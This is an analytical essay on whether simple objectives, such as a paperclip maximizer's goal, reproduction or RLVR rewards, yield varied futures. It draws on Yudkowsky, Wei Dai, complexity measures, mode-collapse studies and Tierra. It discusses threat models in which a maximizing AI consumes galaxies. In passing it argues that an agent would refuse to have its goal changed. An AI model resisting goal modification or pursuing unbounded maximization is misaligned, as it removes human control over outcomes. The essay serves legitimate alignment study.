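# Can simple objectives produce futures that humans would judge rich and worthwhile?

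## The dispute and the ideas it needs

Theorists of artificial intelligence have long asked what a very capable agent would make of the world if it pursued a simple objective without restraint. An objective here is either what an agent tries to bring about or what a process such as evolution selects for. It is simple if someone could state it in full in a few lines of text or code, without data about what people prefer. "Make as many paperclips as possible" and "leave offspring" are both simple in this sense. Many writers on AI risk expect such objectives to lead to a future of dull repetition. Biology seems to be evidence against this, because selection for reproduction, one of the simplest objectives, produced the great variety of life on Earth.

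Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, gave the pessimistic view its best-known form in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He would accept a very strange future as a good one, even a galaxy of beings who look like nothing on Earth, trade goods nobody can now imagine and live lives no human could follow. Without that inheritance, he expects a future that "ends up looking dull" rather than alien and wonderful.

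The essay's stock example is the paperclip maximizer. A maximizer is an agent that picks whichever available action leads to the most of what its objective measures, in this case paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks it would not tire of them, because boredom is a human peculiarity rather than something every mind must have. He also thinks nothing better would turn up by luck, since good things come about when some agent values them and acts to make them. In his view, people who would happily let the future go its own way are unknowingly relying on a taste for variety that exists only in human brains.

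Evolution is an awkward case for that last step, because it produced orchids and octopuses though no agent valued them beforehand. Yudkowsky knows this, and credits human values to the "morally miraculous stupidity of evolution", but a reader may still wonder why something like that could happen only once. In 2010 Tim Tyler, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argued that a goal as short as "trying to have as many offspring as possible" had led to "immense diversity and complexity". Tyler added that only people on that forum seemed to find this hard to accept.

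### Complex values and complex outcomes

Tyler was replying to Wei Dai's *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010). Dai, a computer engineer, started from a doctrine common on LessWrong called the complexity of value, the idea that what people care about cannot be reduced to one or a few rules. According to Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, an AI that had to act well without consulting humans further would need a large amount of data in its goals. The entry draws on the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to want for their own sake. The list includes life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, and adventure and novelty, and none of these seems to be a form of another. A short instruction to learn human values from humans is not a counterexample to the doctrine, because the data then comes from people.

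Dai accepted the doctrine but objected to inferring from it that agents with complex values will build a complex future. An alien could have all the values of an ordinary human plus a desire to fill the universe with orgasmium, an imaginary matter that does nothing but feel pleasure, and could care about this vastly more than any of its other goals. As long as it couldn't fulfill that desire, the alien would live much as people do. But a superintelligent AI given the alien's values would fill the universe with orgasmium, so values as complex as any human's would produce a future about as simple as possible.

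Dai suspected that humans might resemble the alien more than they suppose. Most human wants are quickly satisfied. If only a few keep growing with the resources available, those few will determine what most of the universe looks like. Dai noted that this argument assumes separate values add up. If some of them multiply instead, so that a great deal of one is worth little without another, the easily satisfied wants matter too.

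Conversely, simple values need not lead to a simple outcome, as Dai noted in a parenthesis and Tyler argued at more length. Tyler's handiest example is the game of Go, where the objective is simply to win but the programs that play well are complex. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo has since made the example stronger. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how training by self-play led AlphaGo to winning moves that human professionals would rarely choose, and then to new ways of beating even people who had studied its earlier ones. All this variety lies inside a board game that humans invented, and Hughes and colleagues count that as a limit.

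### A law, a selection pressure and a goal

The offspring, the Go programs and a pattern from Conway's Game of Life don't all show the same thing, though Tyler cited them together as if they did.

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It runs on an endless grid, where each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are live, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead. Under these rules, a five-cell pattern called the R-pentomino keeps changing for 1,103 steps. When it settles, it has 116 live cells and has sent off six gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Enthusiasts have built working computers inside the game. But the rules work like laws of physics and contain no objective, so nothing ranks the patterns or selects the best ones. Most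 starting patterns settle into still shapes and small repeating ones. The game shows that short rules can produce intricate results, but it is not evidence about what happens when something optimises hard for a short objective.

Reproduction can serve as an objective even if nobody holds it as a goal. Evolution is a selection process in which variants that leave more descendants spread and the rest dwindle, without any foresight. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, liken it to a single run of one algorithm that invented all of nature. The criterion is simple, but what satisfies it depends on the climate, the chemistry and the other organisms around, so the result reflects many details of the planet. The creatures that evolved did not have the criterion itself as a goal. As Yudkowsky pointed out in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), no brain represented the idea of natural selection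 until less than two centuries ago. Animals instead had separate drives, for food, mates or company, that tended to result in descendants.

A planner that wanted descendants for their own sake would work very differently from evolution, even though their objectives can be described in nearly the same words. In the thread under Dai's post, Tyler asked whether a cockroach is a paperclip maximizer, since it acts as though it wanted to fill the universe with its DNA. Someone answered that an unconscious, superintelligent "cockroach-type thing" that did fill the universe with its DNA would qualify. A selection process tries changes to whatever already exists and keeps those that work in the immediate circumstances. A maximizer compares every route it can think of and takes the one that best meets its objective, even if that leaves no orchids.

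People want some things for their own sake (terminal value) and others only as a means to something else (instrumental value). A means keeps its value only until a better one is available. Arbital gives the example of an AI whose only objective is happiness. If the AI can make only small changes, it may well give people more freedom, since a little more freedom makes them a little happier. If it were very powerful, a large number of brains set to maximum happiness would best meet its objective, and the AI would no longer have a reason to give people freedom.

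Tyler's partial answer was that filling the universe with orgasmium would take interstellar travel, nuclear fusion, the farming of stars and perhaps the conquest of other civilizations, so even this crude goal would produce enormous complexity. A critic in the thread replied that an agent with a button that did the whole job at once would press it, and that the complexity people care about is mainly that of conscious minds and their societies. Tyler reasonably found the button far-fetched, since no such button exists and the work of expansion could stay complex for a very long time. The critic still seems right that this complexity is only a means, which the agent would drop as soon as it stopped serving the goal.

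### Why no single measure captures richness

Whether a future is rich and worthwhile is a human judgment that no instrument can measure directly, so researchers use stand-ins. The simplest is variety, the number of different things an outcome contains under some stated measure of difference. The measure has to be chosen first, and the choice affects the count. A thousand species of beetle count as a thousand things by species but only one by body plan. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a simulated world, raises the further difficulty that systems that keep inventing will differ in ways nobody thought to list.

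Other stand-ins come from the theory of computation. One is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. A one-line program can print a blank page of 3,000 characters. A page of the same length from *Romeo and Juliet* compresses a good deal, because words recur and some are much more common than others, but it still needs a much longer program. A page of 3,000 random letters has no pattern to exploit, so its shortest program has to contain practically the whole page. This measure therefore ranks the random page first, Shakespeare second and the blank page last, but no reader would rank them that way.

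Counting differences works no better. Two pages of static differ at nearly every position, so a library of static is more varied than a library of plays on a letter-by-letter count. Quantity is also a misleading measure. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* describes a program that prints every possible book in order and is far shorter than a program that prints only *Romeo and Juliet*.

In *Complexity in the Universe*, the IBM physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure, logical depth, that classifies the three pages correctly. An object's logical depth is the time that the shortest, or nearly shortest, programs need to produce it. To make this exact, Bennett imagined a computer that runs a random program. Let P(x) be the probability that it prints x and stops, and let Pₜ(x) be the probability that it does so within t steps. If Pₜ(x)/P(x) is less than 2⁻ᵇ, then x is t steps deep with b bits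 of confidence, which means that programs that finish within t steps contribute only a small fraction of the probability of producing x. The blank page is shallow because a short loop prints it at once. The static is also shallow because the program that contains it only has to copy it out. A page of Shakespeare should be deep because it is hard to explain except as the product of a long history of evolution and culture.

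Depth fails as a measure of value elsewhere, though. Bennett had picked up the pull-tab of a beer can outside the conference hotel. He judged that this worthless object made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilization that produced it, because it was so unlikely to exist without one. Asked to compare it with the Alhambra, Bennett thought the palace deeper, "but maybe not much". The computer scientist Nick Szabo (1994), in *Measuring Complexity*, concluded that depth sometimes accompanies value but objectively measures how much work it took to make a thing, and that prizing a thing for that work is a mistake close to Marx's labour theory of value.

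These measures help with a mathematical objection that Tyler met in the thread. Suppose there are finitely many possible outcomes. A program can score each one by the objective and print the first with the top score. The Kolmogorov complexity of that outcome therefore cannot exceed the complexity of the set of outcomes plus that of the objective, plus a constant. This seems to imply that a simple objective must have a simple optimum. Tyler replied that a real galaxy contains a great deal of information, which ends up in whatever an agent builds there. He added that a simple problem can have complex solutions, since sin x = 0 has infinitely many roots and most take a long time to write down. The critic settled for the weaker claim that no simple problem has *only* complex solutions.

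Even if the objection holds, an outcome with a short description may take an immense computation to produce and may seem far from dull to whoever lives in it. The Mandelbrot set, for example, is a fractal with endless fine detail that comes from a very simple rule. A bound on Kolmogorov complexity therefore allows both a universe of paperclips and something like the history of life.

All of these measures apply to a finished object. Open-endedness is a system's capacity to keep producing new and interesting things without reaching a stable state, and researchers disagree about what that takes. According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), some require only a steady supply of novelty, while others require complexity that can grow without limit. Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer who tries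 to predict what comes next. A system is open-ended for that observer if its products keep getting harder to predict from any fixed stock of experience, and if more experience always makes a given product easier to predict. A television showing static fails the first condition, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, nothing new appears. A television that jumps between unrelated random channels keeps surprising the observer but fails the second, because the earlier channels don't help predict the next. The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Aircraft designs that are both new and instructive to an engineering student would be incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace.

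Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, find this insufficient, since an agent might produce novel and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything. They ask how much information about its environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and call the environment open-ended if some agent can keep that amount growing in proportion to time. This is impossible with a fixed, finite list of actions, because choosing from such a list never takes more than a fixed amount of information. It is possible in an environment they construct, where the agent can switch on any finite selection from an endless supply of features. Each feature has its own hidden effect on reward, and most reduce it, but there are always more good ones to find. The agent seeks more reward in both cases, and how much there is to learn in doing so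 depends on the environment. This is a reason to be wary of any claim about what a simple objective produces by itself.

Yudkowsky and Tyler were thus disagreeing about three questions. The first is the factual question of what fixed targets, reproduction, novelty and learning each produce, both when a selection process favours them and when a maximizer pursues them. The second is whether people would value the results or merely find them complicated. The third is how far it would weaken the argument that a powerful agent with the wrong goal would leave the future barren if some simple objectives do fill a world with variety.

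## What happens when one fixed goal is pushed to its maximum

The paperclip maximizer has a fixed goal, so it always scores every possible outcome by the same standard. Whether such an agent would leave a dull universe is partly a mathematical question, because one can study the best outcome under a short formula without knowing much about the agent.

### How complex the best outcome has to be

The objection that Tyler met in the 2010 thread fits into one formula. Let S be the finite set of possible outcomes, U the utility function (the rule that scores them) and x* the first outcome with the top score. Then

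K(x*) ≤ K(U) + K(S) + c

where K stands for Kolmogorov complexity and c for the few lines of code that search through S. This is a special case of a rule that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. A deterministic procedure f can add no more information to its input than its own description contains. Running time doesn't matter, and the program may need longer than the age of the universe.

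The bound applies only to the *first* of the best outcomes, and there may be many others. In Tyler's example, sin x = 0, zero is a very simple root. The root nπ solves the equation just as well, but it takes more than 3,300 bits to write down if n is a string of 1,000 random digits.

When many outcomes satisfy a simple goal equally well, nearly all of them can be complex. Suppose an agent has a grid of 100 by 100 cells and wants exactly half of them to be black. One simple solution is to make the left half black and the right half white. But there are about 2⁹⁹⁹³ solutions, far more than there are short programs to print them, so fewer than one in 8,000 has a description shorter than 9,980 bits. Almost every solution is therefore about as complex as a random picture. It also looks like one, so this complexity may be only noise. The goal gives the agent no reason to prefer simple solutions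 or complex ones, so what it makes will depend on its habits or on accident.

Tyler's other point, that a real galaxy contains a great deal of information, affects the term K(S). An agent in a real galaxy can only choose among outcomes it can reach from there, and describing those outcomes requires specifying where the stars and planets are. The bound then becomes so large that it rules out very little. But the information may not survive into the outcome. A maximizer that extracts the iron from an asteroid, for example, destroys the asteroid's shape. People also may not want the information to survive. Szabo compares a hot gas with the DNA of a California condor. Both take many bits to describe, but the process that makes the gas doesn't select one arrangement over another.

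When outcomes can be infinite, some simple problems have only complex solutions, contrary to the claim the critic in the thread had settled for. A tile here is a unit square with coloured edges, and two tiles may touch only where their colours match. *Complex Tilings* constructs a finite set of tiles that can cover the infinite plane, but only in patterns where every n by n square has Kolmogorov complexity at least n. *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) gives another proof of nearly the same result. "Cover the plane with these tiles" is therefore a short problem with no simple solution. The bound fails here because no program can go through infinite tilings one by one and check each to the end.

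The exception is narrower than it sounds. *Complex Tilings* also shows that any set of tiles able to cover the plane can do so in a pattern where the complexity of an n-by-n square grows only in proportion to n, though the square holds n² tiles. A 1,000-by-1,000 square has a million tiles but may have to contain only some thousands of bits of information. An agent with a finite floor can avoid even that much complexity. It can list every way of tiling the floor and take the first, which has a very short description. If the floor is large, that pattern can't be extended over the whole plane, but an agent whose only goal is to tile its floor doesn't need to extend it.

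Even where the bound is tight, the best outcome may be logically deep. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, imagines a history of the Earth in which a pseudorandom number generator, a short program whose output looks random, determines everything that chance determined in ours. The complex objects in that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity but about the same logical depth as those in ours.

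AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned without human games. The rules and the training method are both short, so by standard measures the large trained network contains almost no information, a conclusion that Finzi and colleagues regard as clearly wrong. They propose an alternative measure, epiplexity, which depends on how much computing time an observer has. The observer looks for the model that minimises the combined length of the model and whatever it fails to predict, and epiplexity is the length of that model alone. Pseudorandom numbers have almost none, because nothing in them helps a limited observer to predict more. The Game of Life can have a good deal, because an observer who can't compute every step has to learn what the various moving objects are and how they behave.

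The depth of a simple goal's optimum depends on the goal. Bennett gives a reason to be pessimistic about goals that call for large numbers of one thing, because copying an object hardly changes its depth. When a single bacterium falls into a flask of sterile nutrient, the organized complexity in the flask jumps, but the growth of a whole culture from that bacterium adds little more. A universe of paperclips would likewise be barely deeper than one paperclip. Depth can also decline. In Bennett's example, a simple simulated system gets deeper for a long time, then ends up shallow again because the evidence of its history has decayed. An agent that melted down its laboratories for wire would similarly destroy the evidence of its own history.

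### Why adding up leads to copies

Suppose the reachable universe consists of N equal regions and the agent fills region i with some arrangement xᵢ. If the goal is a simple sum, the total value is

V = v(x₁) + v(x₂) + … + v(x_N)

No term depends on any other, so the agent gets the highest total by picking the best arrangement for each region separately. The regions are all alike, so if there is a single best arrangement, the agent uses it in every region. Even if the best arrangement scores 10 and the next best scores 9.99, the second appears nowhere in the universe.

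This argument holds even if v is complex. v could be as complicated as a person's whole idea of a good afternoon, and maximizing the sum would still produce N copies of the same afternoon. Wei Dai's alien is an example of how complex values can lead to a simple future, and maximizing a sum is one common way for that to happen.

This assumes that the regions are alike and don't affect each other. Real regions differ, and the best way to make paperclips near a bright star is probably not the best way in a cold dust cloud, so the mines and furnaces should vary with the raw materials. But the differences the agent finds limit this variety, and its goal gives it no reason to add to them.

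The outcome changes if each type of thing has diminishing returns. Suppose the agent devotes a quantity qₖ of its resources to type k, which contributes vₖ√qₖ to the total. The total is largest when the marginal value vₖ/(2√qₖ) is the same for every type, because otherwise the agent could increase the total by moving resources from one type to another. This makes qₖ proportional to vₖ². For three types with values 10, 9 and 8, the squares are 100, 81 and 64, so the shares are about 41%, 33% and 26%. The total is then more than 50% larger than if the agent put everything into the best type.

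Other curves give other divisions of the same three types:

| Contribution of each type | Share of value 10 | Share of value 9 | Share of value 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v × q | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| v × q⁰·⁹ | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| v × √q | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| v × ln q | 37% | 33% | 30% |

Each of these objectives fits in one line of code, and they differ by a few characters, so the amount of variety depends on the objective's shape and hardly at all on its length.

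The diminishing returns have to apply to each type separately. An agent that values the square root of the *total* number of paperclips gains less from each new one, but it still does best by making as many as possible in the most efficient way. With a value of √(q₁q₂), doubling all resources doubles the value, so there are no diminishing returns overall, but the best division between the two types is half and half. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* sorts moral views by whether the value they can achieve grows in proportion to resources, faster or more slowly, but this doesn't determine whether the best future on a given view is varied.

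One of the essay's examples is total utilitarianism, which implies that enough happy people can add up to any amount of value. If the theory simply adds up happiness, the best outcome consists of copies of whichever life yields the most happiness for the resources it takes. A theory that serious philosophers defend can therefore lead to the same repetition as a silly goal like making paperclips, because both maximize a total.

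An objective with diminishing returns also needs a rule for when two things belong to the same type. If the slightest change of colour makes a new type, the agent will fill the universe with the same paperclip in every possible shade. Writing down a standard of difference that people would accept takes more than the single symbol for a square root, and it's not obvious that anyone could do it in a few lines.

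### Repetition in trained language models

When several options earn exactly the same reward, any of them could win out in theory, but training a language model tends to favour one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward is about as simple and fixed as an objective can be, and every correct answer earns the same amount. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) examines what happens to the variety of correct answers. Its benchmark, ModeBench, contains problems with many solutions, such as colouring a graph or writing Python code. The checker records which solution the model found as well as whether it was right, so rewording a solution doesn't count as finding a new one.

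One study measured variety as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. It compared this figure before and after training a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, using three training methods on five kinds of problem. The figure fell in 14 of the 15 cases. Before training, the model could solve 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, that number fell to as few as 22.

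Much stronger models repeat themselves even more. Seven frontier models solved 99.1% of the problems on the first three levels of difficulty, but two correct answers to the same problem differed only 23% of the time. The figure was 57% for the most varied of the small models, which solved about a quarter of its problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every graph correctly at the third level but produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings in eight attempts at each graph. On Python problems with several hundred valid solutions, it found between one and four in about 500 attempts. D'Aliberti and colleagues tested only the finished models, so the figures can't show how much of the narrowing came from reinforcement learning.

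Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the narrowing with a short equation. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model currently produces outcome i, and let aᵢ be the outcome's advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's average reward. In an idealised form of training,

rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

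Suppose a model gives one correct answer 11% of the time and another 10% of the time, and all its other answers are wrong. A correct answer earns 1 and the average reward is 0.21, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.79. The training update for each answer is proportional to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.087 for the first and 0.079 for the second. The first answer therefore pulls further ahead, which makes its next gain larger. It wins because it was already slightly more common, even though the two answers are equally good.

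d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute this collapse to the learning process, not to the reward. They add that a solution that has become rare seldom turns up in the samples the model learns from, so training almost never brings it back. Sinha and colleagues, whose analysis they extend, go slightly too far in calling the collapse inevitable and blaming the objective itself, the maximization of expected reward. By their own equation, if every outcome earned exactly the same reward, all advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change. A planner that doesn't learn by trial and error would have a different reason to repeat itself, since designing a second, equally good paperclip would use resources without any gain.

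Chance events early on determine which answer a model settles on, so different models settle on different ones, and d'Aliberti and colleagues found more solutions by pooling the answers of two models than by using either alone. A universe divided among several maximizers with the same loosely specified goal might therefore be somewhat more varied than one controlled by a single agent. D'Aliberti and colleagues also improved both variety and accuracy without changing the reward, by storing one example of each correct solution the model had ever found and rehearsing all of them equally.

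Sinha and colleagues instead change the objective by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. Training can then settle where probabilities are proportional to rewards. This is equivalent to giving each outcome logarithmic returns, so rewards of 10, 9 and 8 lead to the shares in the last row of the table. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, a standard method put most of its probability on one region, while the modified method covered all four.

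A more common remedy is to penalize the model for moving away from what it was before this training. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the optimal probability of an answer y is then proportional to π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β), where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, R(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If three answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 10, 9 and 8, a β of 1 gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. With a β of 0.1, the best answer gets more than 99.99%. In the experiments of *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), diversity kept falling without this penalty. The penalty preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy, and it helped only if the starting model was already reasonably capable.

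For a language model, though, the starting probabilities come from a huge amount of human writing. An objective that refers to them depends on human data, so in that sense it isn't simple, and some of the variety it preserves came from people. The penalty also only spreads probability over many separate answers. A chatbot gives millions of answers, so its users see the spread. But an agent that chose one of several plans for a galaxy at random, and then carried out that plan everywhere, would still produce a uniform galaxy.

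### Exploring first and repeating afterwards

A real agent doesn't know the best arrangement at the start and has to search for it. Yudkowsky discusses this search in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. He thinks people should tire of an activity once it no longer teaches them anything, such as playing one level of Super Mario Brothers for ever, even if the colour of each pixel changes slightly. They needn't tire of breathing, which is too basic to vary, or of thinking, which covers an immense range of possibilities.

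Evolution presumably gave people boredom because it made them explore. People now want novelty for its own sake, whereas a maximizer would explore only as a means to its goal. Yudkowsky expects a paperclip maximizer to start by putting a lot of resources into finding better ways to harvest matter and make paperclips, while repeatedly using the best method it knew at the time. As the improvements got smaller, it would do less research and make more paperclips. He thinks aliens without human boredom might treat fun similarly, and spend their whole civilization playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they had found.

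Decision theorists call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and their simplest model of it is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. At each step, a player pulls one of several levers whose average payoffs are unknown. Good strategies try all the levers for a while and then pull the best one nearly every time. The chance that a better lever still looks worse because of bad luck falls exponentially with the number of trials, so the amount of exploration needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

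Suppose a learner explores about 100 × ln T times in T steps. In 10,000 steps it explores about 920 times, or 9% of the time. In a billion steps, a future 100,000 times as long, it explores about 2,070 times. This is little more than twice as much exploration, and it takes up only two millionths of the steps.

The logarithmic result depends on having a fixed, finite set of levers whose payoffs don't change. If the payoffs drift, the player has to keep checking them. If the supply of levers is endless, as in the environment that Zhu and Van Roy constructed, an agent that only seeks reward can keep learning forever. A pessimist about maximizers has to believe that making paperclips is more like the fixed, finite case than either of these.

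*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an agent that can't calculate the optimum in advance. A superintelligence wants to eat tasty cheesecake and can only find out how good a recipe is by trying it. Over the first million years, it uses up one of its billion galaxies trying every plausible kind of cheesecake, without ever eating the same kind twice. When further improvements have become negligible, it turns the remaining galaxies into the best kind it has found. It knows that a human would be bored, but it doesn't care.

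### How much there would be to discover

Critics of Yudkowsky have replied that boredom is less of a human accident than he suggests. They argue that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to move on when an approach stops producing results, because sticking with one approach for too long makes its search worse. On this view, human boredom roughly approximates the best way of searching, and a superintelligence would approximate it more closely.

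A stronger version of the reply is that an agent would have to do many other things to reach its goal, and people would find them interesting. Proving theorems, inventing technology, studying its own origins (which include human history) and playing games that rehearse a meeting with aliens would help with nearly any goal. People do these things partly because they help with their own goals, so they would recognise them as interesting. A maximizer would also have far more computing power and harder problems than humanity has ever had. One LessWrong commenter expected the life of a paperclip maximizer to supply material for many books more interesting than everything written on Earth so far. The commenter thought such a future might well contain more of value than all of history so far, but didn't claim it would come anywhere near the best possible one.

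Most of this seems right as a prediction about behaviour. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an essay written against such replies, accepts that a capable AI would have to notice what surprises it and investigate until it understood. But the essay objects that people confuse three meanings of curiosity, which can be a pleasure that people value for itself, a drive that evolution installed, or a set of behaviours that help an agent understand the world. The argument from usefulness shows only that an AI would have the behaviours. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests how an agent might have them without the drive. The agent could estimate the value of information, meaning how much a discovery is likely to help with its goals. It would learn from experience that odd noises are usually worth investigating and that discoloured patches of ground are worth a look if looking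 takes little effort.

One commenter under the essay doubted that such an agent would behave curiously. Animals need curiosity because each has to learn about the world within one lifetime, but a large population of machines that pooled their experience could do well even if each machine stuck to one hypothesis until the hypothesis succeeded or destroyed the machine. Another commenter expected powerful AIs to have real curiosity drives by default. A superintelligence can plan useful investigations, but an AI first has to become superintelligent, and an extra reward for exploring is a very effective way to train it. That is plausible. *If Anyone Builds It* replies that an AI with such a drive might well exchange it for a more efficient calculation, but this is hard to reconcile with another argument on the same page. An agent that wants titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants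 happiness, because there would then be fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an agent that wanted discovery for its own sake would refuse to give up that drive. Such an agent would also have a second goal, so it would no longer be a test of what a single fixed goal leads to.

How long the interesting phase lasts for an agent with a single goal depends on how much its methods can improve. Suppose it has a process that yields 99.9% of the paperclips that physics allows. Further research could then gain at most 0.1%, and the agent would lose paperclips if it spent more than a thousandth of its resources on that research. It has a reason to work on a mathematical problem only if the answer would affect its output, and near a physical limit hardly any answer would. This applies even though, as critics have pointed out, an agent could never run out of mathematics, because some problems are undecidable,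 meaning that no single method solves every case.

Games are a small-scale example of pushing one goal to its maximum. Computers have worked out perfect play for chess endings with few pieces, and one participant in these discussions said the moves often look arbitrary even to experts. The ideas that make chess enjoyable don't explain them. The same participant said that strategies vary most among players of middling strength, and that there are few ways to play among beginners or near perfection. If the same is true of engineering, a maximizer would be more interesting while it was still improving than when it neared perfection.

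Expansion could keep the agent busy for longer, as Tyler said of orgasmium, because new regions bring new conditions and perhaps other civilizations. But the share of the universe that is busy at any moment may still be small. Suppose the agent's territory grows as a sphere, that adapting to local conditions occupies an outer shell 1,000 light years thick, and that everything closer to the center than the shell already runs on the final method. When the sphere has a radius of a billion light years, the shell makes up three millionths of the sphere's volume.

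Rivals are the best reason to expect more than that. An agent with a capable opponent can't treat any method as final, because the opponent will look for its weaknesses, so the set of useful methods is no longer fixed. How long this lasts depends on how common other civilizations are and on whether one side wins or the parties reach an agreement, neither of which is known.

A tiny share of a vast universe may still be large. Even one galaxy out of a billion would contain about a hundred billion stars, while all human science so far has come from a single planet. The commenter who expected many interesting books could be right about the early period even if Yudkowsky is right about nearly all the space and time that follow.

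The agent might be the only one there to find such a future interesting, though. Yudkowsky told the commenter he wasn't sure anybody would be there to see it, and that definitely nobody would be there to be happy about it. The commenter replied that a maximizer would still build a detailed model of the world and of itself and track progress towards its goal, and that happiness might be little more than such a signal. Yudkowsky considered this a plain mistake about what happiness is. If Anyone Builds It argues that competence doesn't require feelings, citing the chess program Stockfish, which beats the best humans without needing the thrill of winning. But Stockfish shows this only for chess. No one has a theory of consciousness good enough to settle whether an agent that does science and models its own mind has feelings, so nobody can rule out that the maximizer's work would involve some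 kind of experience. If it doesn't, the whole exploratory phase is valuable only if complexity that no one experiences has value.

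## Survival and reproduction as the objective

Rivals could keep a maximizer inventive for a long time, but a maximizer might never meet a rival. Selection for reproduction creates rivals immediately, because every new organism needs food and space that others could use. A world of things that merely copy themselves may therefore become more varied than one designed by a single planner.

### How copying can lead to variety

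Natural selection works on copies that contain errors. If every copy were perfect, the organisms that multiplied fastest at the start would crowd out the rest, and nothing new would follow. Errors keep producing variants, which can spread by beating existing organisms at their own way of life or by living on something those organisms leave unused.

Suppose an island produces 200 units of soft seeds and 100 units of hard seeds a year. One kind of finch eats only soft seeds and another eats only hard ones, and each unit of food lets a bird leave one descendant. If the island has 200 soft-seed finches and only 10 hard-seed finches, the soft-seed finches leave one descendant each on average and the hard-seed finches leave ten. The hard-seed population grows to 100 birds and stops. Neither kind can drive out the other, even though selection favours only leaving descendants.

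Crowding gives each kind of finch diminishing returns, and nobody has to define the kinds, because they depend on what the finches eat. Two finches count as the same kind to the extent that each eats what the other would have eaten, so a slight change of plumage doesn't give a finch a new source of food. Competition for the same food can also reduce variety. If two populations ate the same seeds and one raised slightly more chicks from the same amount, the other would die out.

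The ways to make a living aren't fixed, though. Hawks can live by eating finches, and lice can live on hawks. Each species is part of the environment of others, so a new one changes what can succeed next. Evolution can't jump straight to the best design, so lineages with different histories often solve the same problem differently, as insects and mammals did with eyes.

A planner that wanted as many copies as possible of one genome would have reasons to undo all of this. It would correct copying errors. If it wanted soft-seed finches, it would replace the hard-seed plants with soft-seed ones and have 300 birds of one kind. If only the genome counted, it would soon stop making birds and make DNA directly, because a kilogram of pure DNA needs no food and holds about 300 trillion copies of the human genome, many times more than a human body does.

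Organisms can diversify even where an experimenter gives them little opportunity. In his long-term evolution experiment, the biologist Richard Lenski grows *E. coli* bacteria in flasks. He designed the flasks to be as simple as possible, which he expected to limit new functions and complex ecologies, but the bacteria still evolved new ways of living in them. Because their ancestors had already evolved for billions of years, though, the bacteria can't show what reproduction leads to from a simple start. Researchers in artificial life, the study of life-like processes in computers and other made systems, try to find out.

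### Parasites in Tierra

Thomas Ray's *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Ray, an ecologist, hoped to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. He wrote a single program of 80 instructions that measured its own length, reserved some memory and copied itself there one instruction at a time. Programs took turns on the processor. When the memory was about 80% full, the system began to delete programs, mostly the older and more faulty ones. Random bit flips mutated the programs, and selection depended only on how well they persisted and copied themselves.

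Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. The original program used short patterns as labels, with 1100 at its copying routine and 1110 at its end. A single flipped bit could turn 1100 into 1110. The mutant then measured its length only up to that label, got 45, and left the copying routine out of its offspring. These parasites couldn't reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run each other's code, so they used a neighbour's copying routine. They had less code to copy than their hosts, so they multiplied faster.

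The programs' later evolution looks a good deal like ecology. Programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite got around the resistance. Hyper-parasites then drove parasites to extinction by capturing the processor time of any that used their code. Close relatives of the hyper-parasites evolved into programs that could reproduce only in groups, and cheaters invaded the groups. Within 100 million executed instructions, about a dozen sizes of program coexisted. Ray had designed none of these ways of life, and most couldn't have existed before the programs they exploited.

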